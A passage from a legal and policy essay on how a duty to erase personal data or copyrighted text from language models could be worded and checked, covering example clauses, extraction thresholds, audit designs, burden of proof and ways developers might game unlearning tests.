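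The threat of deletion gives developers a good reason to prepare for removal before anyone orders it, and a strong reason to report that a low-compute method has worked. Hutson and colleagues would permit methods such as targeted fine-tuning and adding noise to selected parameters, which make small changes to a finished model. Compressing a model has undone much of the effect of similar methods. Repeatable retraining is much better evidence, but it is practical mainly for models built in shards. Under the proposed order, whether a company could keep an ordinary language model would depend on which tests the regulator chose.

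## How could the duty be worded so that compliance can be checked?

A regulator that wants Maria Keane's home address gone from a chatbot could order the developer to do any of at least five things: delete the address from its training records and leave it out of the next model, end those records' influence on the current parameters, keep the chance of extracting a passage below a stated limit, stop the system from stating the address, or delete the model. The developer could fully comply with the first order while its chatbot kept giving out the address.

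| Duty | What the claimant must identify | Possible proof | Who can check | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the records and leave them out of the next model | Documents, or details to search for | Search of the training set, training logs | An auditor with the data and logs | The current model, and copies that the search doesn't find | Low if the developer was going to train a new model anyway |
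| End the data's influence on the parameters | The same | Logs of retraining, or a certificate for a few kinds of model | An auditor with the data, logs and parameters | The same facts in other documents | Very high, unless the data is in a removable module |
| Keep extraction below a stated probability | The exact text | Calculated probabilities, or many repeated prompts | Anyone with the parameters; less precisely, anyone who can send prompts | Paraphrases, and prompts outside the test | Low for one passage |
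| Stop the system from stating something | The statement | Answers to test questions | Anyone who can use the system | What the parameters hold, and copies that run without the filter | Low at first, but the testing never ends |
| Delete the model | The model, or the data behind it | File searches and a sworn statement | The regulator | Copies that other people hold | The whole model |

For an ordinary language model, "influence" is the hardest of these to check. A drafter can instead require the developer to retrain from scratch without certain documents, and an auditor can check compliance against the training logs. This is the same as the duty about records, plus a date for retiring the old model.

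Many companies apparently do the same without the date. Kota, a senior product manager at Microsoft, writes that privacy teams delete a requester's source data everywhere and exclude the requester from future training, but don't retrain models already trained on the data. Kota considers this the most honest answer, given how the systems work and what regulators have said so far, but notes that no enforcement case has tested it.

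Proposed deadlines differ widely. Hutson and colleagues imagine a settlement that gives a company thirty days to update or retrain its models after each deletion request. They also discuss collecting requests and retraining every few months or once a year, and suggest that policymakers may have to allow this explicitly.

Even with a yearly release cycle, a person can wait more than a year for erasure. Suppose a developer releases a model every January, retires the old one the same day, and closes the training set four months before each release. Someone who makes a request just after the training set closes waits 16 months, and the average wait is ten months. The GDPR gives a controller three months at most to report what it has done.

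The next model must also be built independently of the old one. If the developer trains the old model further, or trains a new one on the old model's answers, the address may carry over.

### Clauses for an address and a song lyric

The clauses below are illustrations and don't come from any law or order. One claimant, Keane, wants her home address removed. The other, a songwriter, wants a lyric removed and has attached its text.

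| Kind of duty | Keane's address | The lyric |
|---|---|---|
| Training records | Within 30 days, the developer must remove the address from every training document that links it to the claimant. It must train its next model from scratch without the unedited documents, and retire every model that used them within 12 months. | Within 30 days, the developer must delete every passage in its training data that shares 20 consecutive words with the lyric. It must train its next model from scratch without those passages, and retire every model that used them within 12 months. |
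| Extraction | When someone enters "Maria Keane lives at", the chance that the model continues with the address must be below 0.1%. | When someone enters any 50 consecutive tokens of the lyric, the chance that the model continues with the next 50 must be below 0.1%, counting versions with up to five changed tokens. |
| Answers | However users ask, the system must not give the claimant's address more often than it would by guessing. | The system must not output more than 15 consecutive words of the lyric, unless the user has supplied them. |

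Either claimant could also ask for a fallback: "If the developer can't prove compliance by 1 June, it must delete the model and every model it built from that one."

Keane's clause about records is much easier to carry out than a request to delete everything about her. An address is a short, distinctive piece of text with few variants, so a program can find most copies. The developer can remove it from a directory page and keep the other locksmiths' entries. But the developer has to keep the address somewhere to recognise it in new data.

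The same clause works less well for the lyric because it would require deleting reviews that lawfully quote the chorus. An exception for lawful quotation would solve that, but someone would then have to judge each quotation, so a program could no longer check compliance.

Extraction works better as a test for the lyric than for the address. The lyric is long enough that a model is very unlikely to produce 50 tokens of it by accident, and the claimant can supply the exact words. The clause about the address covers only one opening phrase, so a stalker could type a different one. The clause about answers solves that problem for Keane, but in the version for the lyric, the limit would have to apply to a whole conversation. Most lines of a song have fewer than 15 words, so a user could otherwise get the whole lyric by requesting one line at a time.

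### Thresholds and tries

The 0.1% limit in these clauses is arbitrary. A lower limit would give more protection but take more work to check. In the table, an auditor sends one prompt repeatedly, and the developer passes only if the text never appears. The middle column shows how many tries the auditor needs so that a developer whose model is exactly at the limit has only a 5% chance of passing.

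| Highest permitted chance per try | Tries needed | Appearances to expect at the limit if users send the prompt a million times |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 100 |

A lyric of 400 tokens contains 301 overlapping stretches of 100 tokens, each of which supplies a prompt and an ending. Checking all of them at the 0.1% limit would take about 900,000 tries. An auditor with the parameters could instead calculate the probability of each exact ending. It is harder to calculate the probability of endings with changed tokens. The search algorithm that Cooper, Lemley and colleagues developed for near-exact copies calculates a guaranteed minimum for this probability, so it can prove a breach of the clause but not compliance with it.

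The same limit also protects the two claimants differently. If a million people a month request a famous lyric, a system at the 0.1% limit will produce it about 1,000 times. If 50 people a year ask where Keane lives, there is about a 5% chance that any of them will get her address that year. But a single answer could let someone harm her, whereas one more copy of the lyric makes little difference to the songwriter. A regulator should therefore set the limit according to how often people are likely to ask and how much harm one answer can do.

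For short facts, a fixed limit can also be unfair to the developer. If Keane's town has 2,000 homes, a system that has learned only the town and picks a home at random will be right 0.05% of the time, so it would fail a 0.01% limit without having learned her address. In a village of 100 homes, it would fail even the 0.1% limit. The illustrative clause on answers therefore refers to guessing. To estimate the guessing rate, an auditor could ask the system where invented residents of the town live and count how often it names Keane's house.

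The clause must also specify the test conditions. The chance of a given output depends on how strongly the system favours likely tokens, which the developer can adjust, and compressing the model can bring back suppressed answers. If the clause doesn't specify these settings, the developer can pass the test under one configuration and run another. The clause should also require the developer to report every attempt. A model exactly at the limit passes only 5% of the time, but a developer that tests such a model 20 times and submits the best result has a 64% chance of passing.

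### Audits and access

Keane can ask a chatbot where she lives, but she can't search its training set. *The Right to Erasure of Personal Information in Large Language Models* (Mo, 2024) proposes that China's data protection authority search training sets on everyone's behalf. Officials would regularly screen them for sensitive information, information collected beyond the developer's stated purpose, and information the developer processed unlawfully. They would then make sure the developer had removed it. To limit the burden, they wouldn't audit the same dataset again unless it had changed significantly. This would help people who never make a request, but it wouldn't show what an existing model has learned.

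Where physically deleting information from the model is technically difficult, Mo would accept "logical erasure", which means making the information inaccessible in outputs. Mo doesn't want developers to escape the duty altogether by pleading technical difficulty. But logical erasure requires that the information can no longer come out at all, and no finite number of prompts can establish that. A regulator that adopted the idea would need a limit like those in the table.

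Audits of altered models need a good comparison. In a common membership inference test, a score of 0.5 means that a program can't tell the deleted records from records the model never saw, and people often take this as proof of forgetting. In *Deletion You Can Check*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) applied the test to small models that they had fine-tuned again without the deleted records. Such models ought to pass. With scientific abstracts, the scores were about 0.47, within the range of 0.45 to 0.55 that they had set for passing. With book extracts, one model scored 0.12 and another 0.26, so both would have failed.

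The comparison books seem to have been the problem. They came from a different group than the deleted books, so the program could tell the two apart for reasons unrelated to the deletion. When Gulati and Wunder instead used unseen extracts from the same source, the second model's score moved from 0.26 to 0.52. They ran this check only after seeing the failure, and on only one of the two models. Still, a regulator that wrote a badly chosen comparison group into an order could punish a developer that had done what the order required.

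The test can also pass a model that the developer has wrecked. On the abstracts, four of seven settings of one gradient ascent method had average scores within the range. But perplexity on the material that the models were supposed to keep had risen at least twelvefold. Gulati and Wunder therefore require the same model to meet three conditions:

- the score is between 0.45 and 0.55
- the loss on the deleted records has moved at least half as far as retraining would move it, while the loss on retained records has moved no more than a fifth of that distance
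- perplexity on retained and new material has risen by no more than 10%

With the model the researchers examined in full, retraining passed the test on the abstracts, but no approximate method passed in any configuration they tried. The condition on movement also needs a control, because an ordinary update that deleted nothing moved the loss on the supposedly deleted abstracts 13% of the way.

This audit requires a few retrained models for reference, which is practical for a company that fine-tuned a small model on its customers' messages, but not for one that wants to audit the original training of a large model. The other calculations are quick. Comparing a record's loss before and after unlearning took less than a tenth of a second on one graphics card. Access is a bigger obstacle, because the auditor needs the model from both before and after unlearning, and an insider with both versions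 could work out who had asked for deletion.

European law may also limit what a claimant can demand. Under Article 11 of the GDPR, a controller need not process additional information just to identify someone. Graßhoff and colleagues question how far the law can require a controller to audit its model for one person's data, because the audit may involve such processing. Attacking a model to find Keane's address could also reveal other people's addresses.

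### Who has to prove what

If Keane has to prove a breach, she can use a screenshot to prove one under the clause about answers, but she has almost no chance of proving that her records still influence the parameters. If the developer had to prove compliance instead, it would have no chance of proving that no prompt could ever produce her address.

A rule could divide the burden of proof. Keane would have to show that the system had given her address, or that the address was in a source the developer had used. The developer would then have to produce its training logs and the results of a specified test. Hutson and colleagues similarly suggest making companies submit their models to third-party testing when someone challenges them. The Munich court came close to dividing the burden this way when it left Suno to explain the matching songs.

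This rule works less well when the model's outputs show no problem. If Keane objects to a developer's use of her posts but never sees them in an answer, she needs to know what was in the training set. Process records then matter more than chatbot tests, and the developer has to start keeping them before anyone complains.

### Passing the test without doing the job

Once developers know a test, they can train for it. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, want companies to give people evidence of deletion, and propose a statistic that a company can calculate from the original and altered models:

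average over the answer's tokens of [log p(token, original model) − log p(token, altered model)]

The difference should be large for the data to be deleted and near zero for everything else. Some unlearning methods don't produce this gap, so the researchers add a round of training that pushes the average difference for the deleted data towards 6. At 6, a typical token is about 400 times less likely than before.

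The company then puts both models into service. The original model drafts each answer, and the system rejects drafts for which the statistic is too high. In tests with invented authors and real texts, systems built this way matched a retrained model on the audit statistic and on resistance to attempts to detect the deletion. But the original model still has everything it learned from the deleted data, and the system can't run without it. The system might well comply with a duty to stop certain answers, but it would fail a duty to end the data's influence even if its audit score were good.

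A developer could satisfy Keane's clause about answers by training the chatbot to give a wrong address, which could send strangers to someone else's home. The clause should therefore require the chatbot to decline to answer.

Keeping the test questions secret makes the tests harder to game, but a regulator could still announce the amount of testing in advance and choose the questions on the day. *Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) treats auditing as a game between a company and a regulator. The company decides how thoroughly to unlearn, knowing that thorough unlearning makes its model less accurate, and the regulator decides how many tests to run. The paper proves that the regulator gets better value for money if it announces the amount of testing in advance, because the commitment changes what the company does.

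Their model builds on certificates whose assumptions large language models don't meet, so the result is only suggestive for chatbots. It also treats a single failed test as a breach, which would be harsh. If each test wrongly failed a compliant company 1% of the time, 63% of compliant companies would fail at least one of 100 independent tests. An order should specify how many failures count as a breach.

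### Should the law name a unit at all?

The GDPR is meant to be technology-neutral, and some lawyers want to keep it that way. They think the law should protect Keane's interest in her data and leave regulators and courts to decide, on the evidence, what that requires of a particular system. *Privacy by Architecture Makes AI Compliance Work* (Hahn and Alva, 2026) argues that there is "no AI exceptionalism" and that companies should apply the old principles, changing only how and where they build them in.

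The best argument for wording the duty without technical units is that such units go out of date quickly. If a legislature had adopted the standard memorisation test of 2022, a model could have passed it and still given many users the text, because the test missed near-exact copies and text that appears only on repeated tries. A technology-neutral duty also covers an address stored in a search index or an assistant's memory, which a duty about parameters would miss.

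The opposing view is that a duty to erase doesn't protect people unless someone can verify compliance. Tiwary and colleagues hold that a person who requests deletion is entitled to evidence of it. Lin and colleagues explain that companies can't simply be trusted to comply, because unlearning makes their models less accurate and users without special access can't tell whether it happened. Some scholars whom Graßhoff and colleagues cite go further and criticise the right to erasure for relying on "outdated metaphors like remembering and forgetting", which may not apply to machines.

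Defenders of neutral wording can answer with the reasonable-efforts standard that Bogen and colleagues expect. Regulators would judge a developer's efforts to suppress information by how hard the information is to extract afterwards. Red teams, people who deliberately try to get around a system's safeguards, could measure that difficulty. Bogen and colleagues also insist that researchers evaluate each method against the law it is meant to satisfy. For example, a filter that blocks every mention of a song might score very well on a general measure and still block parodies that copyright law allows.

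Reasonable care works as a standard for drivers partly because carelessness often causes a visible accident. A developer that ignores Keane's request may never cause one. The standard also depends on what others do, so if every large developer uses filters and none retrains, a court may well find that filters are reasonable.

The two sides could agree on a statute that names the interest it protects and requires a regulator to publish and revise tests. Hutson and colleagues propose joint guidance from American and European authorities, and perhaps a certification mark for systems that can unlearn. They also warn that companies may treat a built-in unlearning function as a formality.

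There are still few tests for checking compliance. According to Jameson's *Mind the gap*, the UK's Information Commission published expectations for developers of generative AI in October 2026, covering five topics that included people's rights over their data. In February 2026, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC registered a project on de-identifying data for machine learning (ISO/IEC, 2026). That guidance could help with training records, but its stated scope doesn't include checking whether data has been removed from a model.

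Without a test, a neutral duty effectively lets each developer choose its own unit, and the practice Kota describes suggests that developers will choose the training record. A legislature could give each official test an expiry date, so that it doesn't outlast the technology, and state who bears the burden of proof when no test is in force. Developers have a reason to help regulators write the next test if they bear that burden, but a reason to delay it if Keane does.
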